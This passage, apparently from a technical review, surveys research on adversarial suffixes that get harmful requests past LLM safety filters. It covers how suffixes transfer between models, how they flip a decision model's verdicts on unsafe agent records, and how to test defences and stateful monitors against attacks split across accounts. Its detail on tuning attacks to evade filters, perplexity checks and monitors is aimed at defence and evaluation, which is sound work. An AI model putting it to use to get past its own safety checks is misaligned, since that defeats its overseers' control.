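In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the transfer test on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each combination of source models and reported the average increase in harmful answers compared with the same requests without a suffix. Suffixes from the combinations Zou and colleagues used produced no average increase on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B did not transfer to Llama 2 13B, or vice versa.

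Despite its title, the study mainly disputes that suffixes transfer between models. A suffix that worked on the model it was developed on usually worked on new requests too. On four models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, suffixes worked even better on 25 unseen requests than on the 25 used to find them. The models that resisted had been further trained on judgments of which answers are better.

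A year later, Huang, Shah and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025). They built one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, using a single model, and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on their own request 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. The best suffix also transferred well to some other models. On one version of Mistral, picking the best suffix raised the success rate from 22% to 82%.

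The researchers picked the best suffix using the same 50 requests they used to score it, which inflates its score. If all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 40%, the best one would still score about 56% by chance. That effect is too small to explain 88%, but it is a good reason to score a winning suffix on fresh requests. They also chose the best suffix separately for each target model, so a real attacker would have to try up to 50 suffixes on the target.

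The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of suffixes are strongly universal. If the share is 8%, the chance that three suffixes include at least one of these is

1 − 0.92³ = 22%

while for 50 suffixes it is

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ = 98%

Results will usually look poor when averaged over three suffixes and good when taken from the best of 50. Both studies also found that suffixes seldom transfer to Llama 2.

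Poor transfer may also reflect a weak attack. Huang and colleagues changed the search so that it also suppresses the internal signal by which a model refuses. For suffixes made on Llama 3, this raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 2% to 22% with the search method Zou and colleagues used, and from 56% to 76% with a different one. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may resist better, but an operator can't infer safety from the failure of one method.

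Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied what makes a suffix spread. For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), they made 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models. Similarity in meaning between the request used to find a suffix and the new request explained at most 5% of the variation in success. A better predictor was how far the suffix moves the model's internal activations away from the refusal direction r, which is the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests:

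push = a · r − a′ · r

Here a stands for the activations without the suffix and a′ for those with it. This measure was the strongest of three predictors on three of the four models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* adds that more universal suffixes dominate the model's attention more strongly just before it starts to answer. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in an embedding model.

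These results don't show that filters share the weakness, because a filter has no refusal to suppress. But the same formula works for a logistic-regression filter. If r is replaced by the filter's weights and a by the text embedding, the formula gives the exact drop in the filter's score. A tester can use it to see whether a suffix shifts every text's score slightly, even if few texts cross the threshold.

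### From a small embedding model to larger ones

Liang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on embedding-based filters. They took words found on the small model sentence-t5-base and added them to texts for filters built on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a newer 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the AUC for one of these words and for the most damaging word found on the large model itself.

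| Filter | Classifier | No suffix | Word from the small model | Word from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Input | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Input | Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Output | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Output | Neural network | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Output | Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

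The borrowed word weakened the input filters nearly as much as the one found on the large model, so an attacker would have gained little from access to that model.

At an AUC of 0.25, the harmless text gets the higher score in three out of four pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. This can happen if only the harmful texts carry the suffix and it pushes their scores below the ordinary range. Reversing the filter's decisions would raise the AUC to 0.75 for such texts, but the operator can't do that because the filter still ranks texts without a suffix correctly.

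The attack was weaker with other words and models. A word from a third embedding model lowered the AUC of the support vector machine from 0.87 to 0.54, but that of the neural network only from 0.88 to 0.87. The choice of small classifier can matter, although all three did badly in the original attack on sentence-t5-base. On two other large embedding models, the most damaging word from the small model lowered the input AUCs from at least 0.95 to between 0.63 and 0.81, and no output AUC fell below 0.67, so those filters still did better than guessing. Both models derive from the language model Mistral, so they hardly count as two independent tests.

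Similar geometry is a plausible reason for a suffix to work on two embedding models. If the models learned from similar text and represent a word similarly, that word could push texts towards the mean direction in each model. The two mean directions can't be compared number by number, because each model arranges its dimensions differently.

There is some evidence against a strong link. Liang and colleagues found different best words for each of the five smaller models they searched, and they report only that some words transfer. Crowded embeddings may explain why most models have such words, but not why two models would share one. It would help to measure the effects of thousands of words in two models and see how closely they agree, instead of following a few successful words.

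The transfer tables compare suffixed texts only with unchanged ones, not with texts that end in an ordinary repeated word, so some of the fall in AUC might come from adding any odd ending. This seems unlikely to explain much of the fall on sentence-t5-base, where words that push away from the mean direction did not lower AUC. The larger models had no such check.

### One decision model, many questions

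An ordinary classifier does one task, so a suffix found on it threatens only that task. Jev, the decision model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used as a filter, answers whatever question the developer sends with the text, and many applications use it. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested whether those applications have the same weaknesses.

The researchers used nine public datasets, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a news item is about sport or a patent is about chemistry. For each dataset, they found one suffix using ten documents and the probabilities that Jev returns. They then added it to up to 30 new documents for which Jev had correctly answered "yes" with a probability of at least 0.8. The suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers to "no", or 43% (95% confidence interval 37% to 49%), while a short neutral note changed none. When the researchers ran the suffixes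 again, 122 answers changed.

The rate varied from 10% to 67% between datasets, so the average is a poor guide to the rate in any one application. Common prompt injections, which openly tell the model what to answer, changed no correct decision in 10,240 comparisons on emails, so an operator who had tested only those would have thought Jev very robust.

To test transfer between tasks, Liu and colleagues tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, which gave 72 combinations. On average, a suffix changed 18% of the answers. One suffix, found on full-length scientific papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, although it changed only 50% on new papers from its own dataset. The other eight suffixes transferred poorly, changing at most about 13% of answers on average, but an attacker needs only one suffix that transfers well.

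Most of these questions were about a text's topic, and none were about whether it was harmful. The closest test to moderation used records of AI agents' actions, which Jev rated for safety on a scale from 0 to 4. The suffix could be twice as long in this test and was placed inside text that the agent had read. It made Jev rate 9 of 30 unsafe records as safe on one dataset (30%, with an interval of 15% to 49%) and 1 of 30 on the other (3%). The more successful suffix was a false note that a reviewer had found the record safe, so it resembled planted evidence more than a meaningless string.

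Even where few verdicts changed, the suffixes lowered the ratings of all 30 records in both datasets, by an average of 0.65 points in one and 0.37 in the other. Neutral filler of the same length changed the average by at most 0.01. A suffix would easily change the verdict on a record that had only just counted as unsafe.

Whether a suffix worked also depended on the form of the question. On five of the nine datasets, suffixes tuned against a true-or-false question changed no answers when Jev chose between named options, but new searches against the named options found other suffixes that did. Adding an instruction to treat the text as untrusted reduced the changed answers from 42 to 7 on four datasets but increased them on the other five, so the total rose from 122 to 155. The suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order, and on those five datasets the instruction happened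 to supply some of those words. An operator therefore has to test the exact question and instructions it uses.

### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses harmful texts that the deployed filter catches at its normal threshold and divides them into three groups: one for finding suffixes, one for choosing the best suffix, and one for measuring its success. The last group should include texts from a second dataset, since real attacks will not resemble the texts used to find the suffix. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), for example, found a suffix using 10 samples and tested it on 500 from a different dataset.

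Each test text needs three versions: unchanged, with the suffix, and with neutral text of the same length in the same place. If the suffix is one word repeated eight times, the neutral version should repeat an ordinary word eight times. Suppose a filter misses none of 200 texts when they are unchanged, 30 when neutral text is added, and 90 when the suffix is added. The 90 misses overstate the effect of the suffix's wording, because neutral text alone causes 30, and blocking the suffix would not prevent those.

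The suffix must also preserve the request's meaning. One of the most effective words Wallace and colleagues found was negative, and a negative word in front of a sentence could change the correct answer. Liu and colleagues barred their suffixes from using words that name the subject of the question. They left film reviews out of their totals because added text can change whether a review is favourable. For a moderation filter, readers can judge whether the request still means the same thing, without knowing which version they have. The tester should also send the request with its suffix to the guarded model with the filter off, because getting past the filter is of little use to an attacker if the model no longer understands the question.

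Repeated queries matter when a filter's scores vary between calls. Jev's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails. If a suffixed text has an average probability of 0.48 for the wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a threshold of 0.5, a single query gives the wrong answer 28% of the time. Over ten queries, the chance that most are wrong is 4%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 96%. The majority result reflects the suffix's effect on a typical decision, while the chance of at least one wrong answer matters if an attacker can keep resending the message. One query is enough if the filter always gives the same text the same score.

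The number of texts limits how precise the result can be. If a share p of n texts gets through, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a rate of 30%, this gives a range of 17% to 48% with 30 texts and 26% to 34% with 500. An AUC of 0.69 measured on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

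These intervals describe how one suffix performs on many texts, but they don't account for variation between runs of the search. Huang and colleagues found that suffixes from ten restarts of the same search varied considerably in how universal they were. The tester should therefore run several searches and report both the average result across suffixes and the result for the best one, measured on fresh texts.

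Tests of transfer between models should use embedding models from different families, not two versions of the same base model. The results should cover every pair in both directions, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. They should also include cases where a suffix made the filter stricter. Meade and colleagues counted such cases as zero, which slightly raises the average. If no transferred suffix works, the tester still has to search for one on the operator's own filter, since a suffix made for that filter may succeed.

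Liu and colleagues spent about $136 on queries to Jev for their whole project, including development, so an operator can afford to repeat the test whenever the embedding model, the classifier or the wording of the question changes.

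## Choosing defences against suffixes

Attackers can find new suffixes so easily that an operator can't keep up by blocking them one at a time. A useful defence has to stop suffixes nobody has seen yet. Most published defences date from 2023 and 2024, when the best-known suffixes looked like random strings and came from GCG, the search method Zou and colleagues used. Newer suffixes are often shorter or more readable, and tests from 2025 and 2026 show how much some of the older defences depended on suffixes looking like gibberish.

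### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts poorly. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter needs only one pass of a small language model over the prompt.

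Perplexity filtering works well against GCG. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities from 5.6 to 320 for plain harmful prompts, while most prompts with GCG suffixes scored above 6,000. But prompts from AutoDAN, a method that produces readable jailbreaks, scored between 12 and 270, so no threshold could separate them from plain prompts. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG.

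The table shows another reason single words are hard to catch. A token's surprise is −log p. The table assumes a 40-token request with a surprise of 3 per token, to which an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish (surprise 10 each), one rare word (surprise 12), or the same rare word eight times. The last row assumes surprises of 12, 6 and then 0.5 for each further repeat, because a language model soon assigns a high probability to a repeated word.

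| Added text | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity of any 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Gibberish | 207 | 22,026 |
| One rare word | 25 | 49 |
| The same word eight times | 19 | 67 |

A single word barely changes a prompt's average surprise, and repeating the word makes the whole prompt look slightly more normal. Scoring short stretches separately helps a lot with gibberish but not much with one word, because harmless prompts also contain unusual names and technical terms. Many of the words that disturb text embeddings are ordinary English words, which would be even less surprising.

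*LatentBreak* (2025) tested such a sliding-window filter, with the threshold set to give a fixed false alarm rate, such as 0.5%. The filter stopped nearly all the optimised suffixes, and AutoDAN as well, but an attack that replaced words inside the request still succeeded fairly often. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) used readable suffixes that averaged about three tokens and never set off its perplexity filter. Against the same filter, an older attack with readable 20-token suffixes succeeded 26% of the time, and three attacks with less readable suffixes never succeeded.

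Results from 2026 are worse, because the attacks contained no gibberish. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity filtering on documents that an attacker plants for a chatbot to retrieve. The AUC was 0.55 and 0.76 on two sets of general questions but 0.20 on financial ones, where the planted documents had a lower average perplexity (11.4) than the harmless ones (20.1). Reversing the filter there to block low-perplexity text would block the most readable legitimate documents.

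### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that GCG suffixes stop working when a few characters change. The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The guarded model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the user receives an answer that matches the majority verdict.

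If each changed copy is harmless with probability α, independently of the others, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N (for even N)

If each changed copy has probability α of defeating the suffix, a vote over ten copies defeats it 99.4% of the time when α = 0.8. When α = 0.3, the vote defeats it only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single changed copy. Voting therefore helps an attacker whose suffix usually survives the changes.

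GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random replacement of characters, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies lowered them to 13.9% and 3.1%. Against PAIR, in which a language model rewords the request, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The guarded model has to answer N altered copies of each prompt instead of answering it once, and the alterations also damage harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

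Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the success rate, but it assumes that every attack fails once k characters of the suffix have changed and never fails before that. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with success rates estimated from observed attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on the attacks measured, and the study covered only models with 7 billion parameters. Robey and colleagues found that an adapted version of GCG did no better against their defence than the original, but they optimised it against a simplified stand-in for the defence, so a better attack may exist. The short suffixes in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* still worked against SmoothLLM, while the older readable suffixes succeeded only 1% of the time.

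An operator could apply the same idea to a filter by scoring N changed copies, which takes much less compute than generating N answers. This defence may still fail against repeated words. If each letter has a 10% chance of changing, an eight-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁸ = 43%, so on average three or four of eight repetitions would survive in each copy. The operator would have to test whether that is enough to mislead the filter, because it depends on the embedding model.

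### Erasing tokens from the end

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, remove the suffix without having to recognise it. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. The filter checks the full prompt.
2. The program erases the last token and the filter checks the rest, then the program erases another, until it has erased d tokens.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

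If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter catches that version, the system blocks the attack, whatever the suffix contains.

Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 filter calls, one for the full prompt and one for each erasure. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 4 milliseconds per call for Prompt Guard 2, so 21 calls in a row take 84 milliseconds. At 43 milliseconds per call, Llama Guard 4 takes 0.9 seconds. Running the calls in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation.

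The guarantee is only as strong as the filter's detection rate on clean text. Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 filter caught 92% of 520 plain harmful requests, so the system is certain to catch at least 92% of the same requests with a short suffix added. A small trained classifier caught all 120 requests in its test. These requests are blunt, however, and on the harder benchmark where Prompt Guard 2 caught half of the harmful prompts, the guarantee would be 50%. For a multi-turn jailbreak made of harmless-looking messages, it would be close to zero.

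Checking 21 versions of each prompt causes more false alarms on harmless prompts, because errors add up over the versions as they do over the messages of a conversation. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per version would block 19% of harmless prompts, but the versions are so similar that errors tend to coincide, which lowers that figure. However, a shortened text can look worse than the original. For example, if someone asks the reading-club chatbot "Who is the murderer in the play we saw last week?", one shortened version is "Who is the murderer".

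Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training their small classifier on shortened harmless prompts. It passed more than 98% of harmless prompts, and the Llama 2 filter passed more than 97%. But the small classifier was tested on only 120 harmless prompts, all written by ChatGPT, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, and real traffic may be harder to classify. An operator should set the threshold using the highest score among all 21 versions of each harmless text. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the guarantee, because the filter misses more plain harmful requests.

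The attacker can also use a suffix that the guarantee doesn't cover. A word repeated 16 times fits within 20 tokens only if it is a single token. The attacker could also add 30 harmless words after the suffix, or put the misleading word at the start. To cover a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter would need to check 1,811 versions. Scattered tokens are even harder to cover, and with up to six of them, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt.

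Versions of this defence that need less computation lose the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked only a random 30% of the shortened prompts, they caught more than 90% of attacks, apparently because a suffix often stops working when only part of it is removed. However, they had tuned the suffixes against the unprotected classifier, and an attacker who knew about the erasures could look for suffixes that still work when shortened.

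An output filter that scores an answer as the guarded model writes it gets the same protection with almost no extra computation. It scores the harmful text before the suffix appears at the end, so it can stop the answer at that point. A filter that waits for the complete answer would have to erase tokens to get the same protection.

### Cleaning the vocabulary

Liang and colleagues recommend removing misspellings, markup and rare foreign words from the embedding model's vocabulary. Alternatively, a developer can reset the numbers that represent such tokens to an average value and then fine-tune the model. Liang and colleagues present no test of either fix. Chen and colleagues propose no concrete fix for the disruptive tokens they found.

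Liang and colleagues' search results suggest how much cleaning might help. The best positive suffix for one embedding model, jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, was a special marker that the model uses to separate texts. It raised the average similarity between texts from 0.62 to 0.73, while the next best token raised it only to 0.65, so blocking the marker would remove most of the effect. On sentence-t5-base, the two best tokens were equally strong, so blocking only one would achieve nothing.

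Ordinary words are the larger problem because no developer could remove them from the vocabulary, and the two strongest negative suffixes for nomic-embed-text-v1 are everyday English words. Removing foreign words would make the filter worse for people who write in those languages. Changing the vocabulary also changes the embeddings, so the operator has to re-embed stored examples and retrain the classifier. A simpler first step is to ensure the embedding software treats special markers in a user's message as plain text.

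### Telling the model to ignore instructions

A filter that answers a question about the text can also include a warning not to follow instructions in that text. The warning helps only if the suffix works as an instruction. In the tests of the decision model Jev, described earlier, the warning increased the number of successful suffixes on five of nine datasets.

Liu and colleagues found that none of these suffixes contained an instruction to the model. A suffix changed no answers after they shuffled its tokens, and almost none after they replaced "no" with "yes" or "false" with "true". The suffixes worked as fixed patterns of words, so a rule against obeying commands doesn't address them.

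After one particular word was deleted from three of the suffixes, they no longer worked without the warning. With the warning, which contains the same word, the shortened suffixes changed 76 of 90 answers.

### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacked texts to a model's training data. For an embedding-based filter, retraining only the small classifier takes little compute. The operator should add the same suffixes to harmless texts as well. Otherwise, the classifier may just learn to flag those suffixes, which does not help against new ones.

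This approach did badly in the broadest test of defences so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original studies had mostly reported success rates near zero. One of the 12, a model trained to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads, had allowed 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time.

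Four of the 12 defences were filters, including Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. The three whose design is public were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. An automated search that could see each filter's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so stricter thresholds would have blocked many harmless texts too.

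According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training of image classifiers brought real robustness only when developers searched for new attacks against the current model throughout training. The 13-second suffix search makes this practical for an embedding-based filter, since 100 rounds would take about 22 minutes of searching. But that search finds words that move embeddings towards the mean direction, and training against them might only push attackers towards other words. The operator would also need to run searches that directly target the classifier's score.

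### Combining filters that make different errors

If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. But false alarms add up, so two filters that each block 2% of harmless texts together block almost 4%. The benefit depends on how rarely the filters make the same mistake, as it does with Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier.

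*Logit-Gap Steering* combined a perplexity filter with Llama Guard 3. GCG's success rate fell to 1% or less, mainly because of the perplexity filter. The more readable suffixes still succeeded about 17% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 accounted for most of the reduction in their success rate. The two filters cover different attacks, but an attacker who uses readable suffixes only has to get past Llama Guard 3.

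Two embedding-based filters are a poor combination, even with different embedding models, because some suffixes transfer between them. It is better to pair an embedding-based filter with a language model that reads the text itself. Even then, the two filters no longer fail independently if an attacker tunes one text against both. Nasr and colleagues got past combined filters and conclude that adding more does not solve the problem. They still consider filters useful against casual attackers, who are probably most of the attackers an ordinary chatbot faces.

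### What an adequate test includes

The results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence for any defence. The 12 defences did not include perplexity filters, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check or mean subtraction, so whether these also fail remains open.

The attacker in a test should know the defence and attack the system with every part switched on. The attacker's search should reward readable text if the system uses a perplexity filter, and should score each suffix on many randomly changed copies of the prompt if the defence makes random changes. If the defence erases parts of the prompt, the attacker should try longer suffixes and other positions. If the operator subtracts the mean embedding, the attacker has to run the search on the corrected embeddings.

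The search also needs enough queries. GCG normally uses about 256,000 to find one suffix, so a test that stops after a few hundred provides little evidence about how well a defence works. Plotting successes against the number of queries shows whether the success rate has levelled off. In Liu and colleagues' searches for suffixes tailored to single texts, the rate was still rising at the limit of 2,000 queries.

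People should attack the system too. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Participants often had little feedback, so hiding the filter's score may slow an attacker but is not a defence by itself. A person should also check the successes, because an attack can fool the model that judges the results.

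Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much work each defence adds for the attacker. An operator who mainly faces casual misuse should measure this added work. A defence that lengthens an attack from seconds to days may be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually gets through.

### Conversation-level detectors that use embeddings

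A detector that reads the whole conversation is still vulnerable to suffixes if it starts from text embeddings. The two-level detector by Hu and colleagues encodes each message with the embedding model multilingual-e5-base. Liang and colleagues tested suffixes on a related English model, e5-base-v2. The best positive suffix raised the average similarity only from 0.69 to 0.71, but the best negative suffix lowered the similarity between a text and its paraphrase from 0.95 to 0.84, a larger drop than on sentence-t5-base. An attacker could add such a suffix to every message and disturb all of the user's summary vectors.

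This exposure is inferred from the detector's design, not from a test. Training may have changed the embedding model enough that words found using the public version no longer work. The detector also uses the vectors of individual tokens, but these come from the same model, so a suffix could distort them too.

Conf-Guard's second score, which Zhang and colleagues calculate from EmbeddingGemma embeddings, may be vulnerable in a different way. It measures how far an answer lies from its nearest harmless examples, and a positive suffix could make an unusual answer look typical. In the earlier simplified model of sentence-t5-base, if the content parts of a harmful answer and its nearest harmless examples have a cosine of 0.2, a positive suffix would raise their overall similarity from 0.77 to 0.83 and reduce the distance from 0.68 to 0.59. This is also an inference, and EmbeddingGemma may behave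 differently.

If Conf-Guard stops a conversation when either score crosses its threshold, it can still catch a suffix that keeps only the embedding score from crossing. If it requires both scores to cross, an attacker can get through by keeping either one from crossing. The first rule is therefore better for an operator who expects suffix attacks, even if the second produces fewer false refusals in ordinary tests.

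### Which defences to try first

An operator with an embedding-based filter can start with mean subtraction, which adds almost no computation. Erase-and-check is the next defence to consider if the filter is fast and catches most harmful requests that have no suffix, because it is the only defence here whose guarantee covers suffixes nobody has found yet. A perplexity filter is worth adding mainly if the logs contain attacks with gibberish suffixes.

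| Defence | Extra cost | What it covers | What gets past it | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction (2025) | Almost none; retraining the small classifier | Suffixes that push embeddings towards the mean | Possibly suffixes found after the repair | One study, without an adaptive attack |
| Perplexity filter (2023) | One pass of a small language model | Long strings of gibberish | Single or repeated words, readable text | Good; several tests from 2025 and 2026 agree |
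| SmoothLLM (2023) | N answers instead of one | GCG and similar fragile suffixes | Some short, readable suffixes; rewording | Good for GCG, indirect for embedding-based filters |
| Erase-and-check (2023) | 21 filter calls for up to 20 tokens | Any suffix up to the chosen length, if the filter catches the plain request | Longer suffixes, words placed elsewhere, requests the filter misses | A proof, but false alarms measured only on artificial prompts |
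| Vocabulary cleaning (2025) | Fine-tuning the embedding model and recomputing stored examples | Rare tokens and special markers | Ordinary words | A recommendation without a direct test |
| Training on known attacks | Retraining, repeated for new attacks | Attacks similar to the training data | Attacks tuned after training | Strong evidence that fixed training sets are not enough |
| Combining unlike filters | The cost of each filter, and more false alarms | Attacks that fool only one filter | Attacks tuned against all of them | Moderate; helps against known suffixes, fails against adaptive attackers |

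## Linking requests across conversations and accounts

Suppose someone asks the reading-club chatbot who had a key to the library, closes the conversation, and asks in a new one who left the dinner table at eleven. A conversation-level detector scores each conversation separately and finds one ordinary question in each. A better detector would not help, because it would still have only one of the two questions to score at a time. If the user also switches accounts, a filter that keeps a record for each account misses the connection too.

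A stateful defence stores earlier requests and uses them to assess new ones. For each request, it needs to store the text or its embedding, a risk score, the time and the account. It should also record whether the answer was sent, since a blocked answer gives an attacker nothing. It then has to group related requests. Groups that are too small split an attack into parts that don't look suspicious, while groups that are too large can make harmless questions from unrelated users look like parts of an attack.

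### One record per user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong guarded model. The weak model splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The defender can trace all of a user's requests to one account, even across conversations, and tries to flag the user before the task is complete.

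The researchers measure what the attacker gains from the strong model as

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of forbidden questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model gets right alone. Questions that the weak model can already answer would show no gain, and a question that the strong model answers directly gives the attacker no reason to split it. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if

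- several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer
- safety-trained Claude models refused it
- weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of the candidates survived, which left 50 biology questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way.

When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised this to 45.3%, or 50.6% with a model trained to split them better. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the best splitting result was about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The gain also depended on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, an open model that answered 73% of the questions alone, gained nothing from GPT-5 and 12 percentage points from Gemini 2.5.

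To test detectors, the researchers mixed parts of the forbidden questions with parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which the same Claude models answer freely. The table gives the detectors' AUC for single prompts and for users.

| Detector | One prompt at a time | Up to 30 most suspicious prompts per user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on such prompts | 0.76 | 0.79 |
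| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Grouping helped the larger model much more than the small one, which suggests that the detector must also be able to reason about how the prompts fit together.

Choosing the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can hide the harmful task among harmless requests. Suppose a user sends 400 prompts, 20 of which belong to the harmful task. The latest 30 contain 1.5 harmful prompts on average. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.76, the 30 highest-scoring prompts contain about 6. The rest are harmless, however, and Brown and colleagues found that enough harmless requests still greatly increased false alarms for every detector they tried.

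Even an AUC of 0.86 is too low to justify severe penalties. With the same kind of bell curves, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless users would catch only about 21% of attackers.

### Grouping requests by content

Keeping a record for each user doesn't help when an attacker splits a request across several accounts. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concluded in 2026 that defences that check one interaction at a time need to be supplemented with monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

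Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary filter scores the new request together with its conversation.
2. The monitor adds the text's embedding to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
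4. If the new request scores high, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block.

The monitor compares each request with the cluster centres instead of with every earlier request, and it rarely uses the language model. About 99% of requests therefore took only slightly longer than with the ordinary filter alone.

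The researchers tested the monitor on cybersecurity exercises that an automated attacker had split across accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, it caught 65.8% of attacks and flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. The ordinary filter caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, even if the attacker had already received most of the answers. The monitor's advantage was larger with 10 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, and real traffic may contain thousands for each attack.

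Six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tried variants of the same jailbreak in many sessions and each attempt added to the evidence.

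*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares requests regardless of which account sent them. It uses an embedding model trained to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even when they have little in common on the surface, and blocks a request that lands close enough to an earlier one. Popular harmless questions would also land close to one another, so TwinGate first uses a second, ordinary embedding model to find near-repeats and gives them the same decision as the original.

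TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of unfamiliar harmful tasks, while flagging less than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, it first intervened at part 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually got one or two answers. The researchers also tested suffixes tailored to move each request away from those already blocked. When the attacker had full access to the trained embedding model, these suffixes raised the attack success rate from about 9% to 18%, compared with 99% without TwinGate.

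Memory is a harder constraint. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes holds about 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, and an attacker can wait longer than that between parts. TwinGate therefore merges similar old entries. It worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, but its performance began to fall with room for 15% and fell sharply at 10%. More hardware would let the operator store more requests, but it would also mean keeping everyone's requests for longer, and Sun and colleagues give privacy as one reason to delete old entries.

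### Two worlds with the same log

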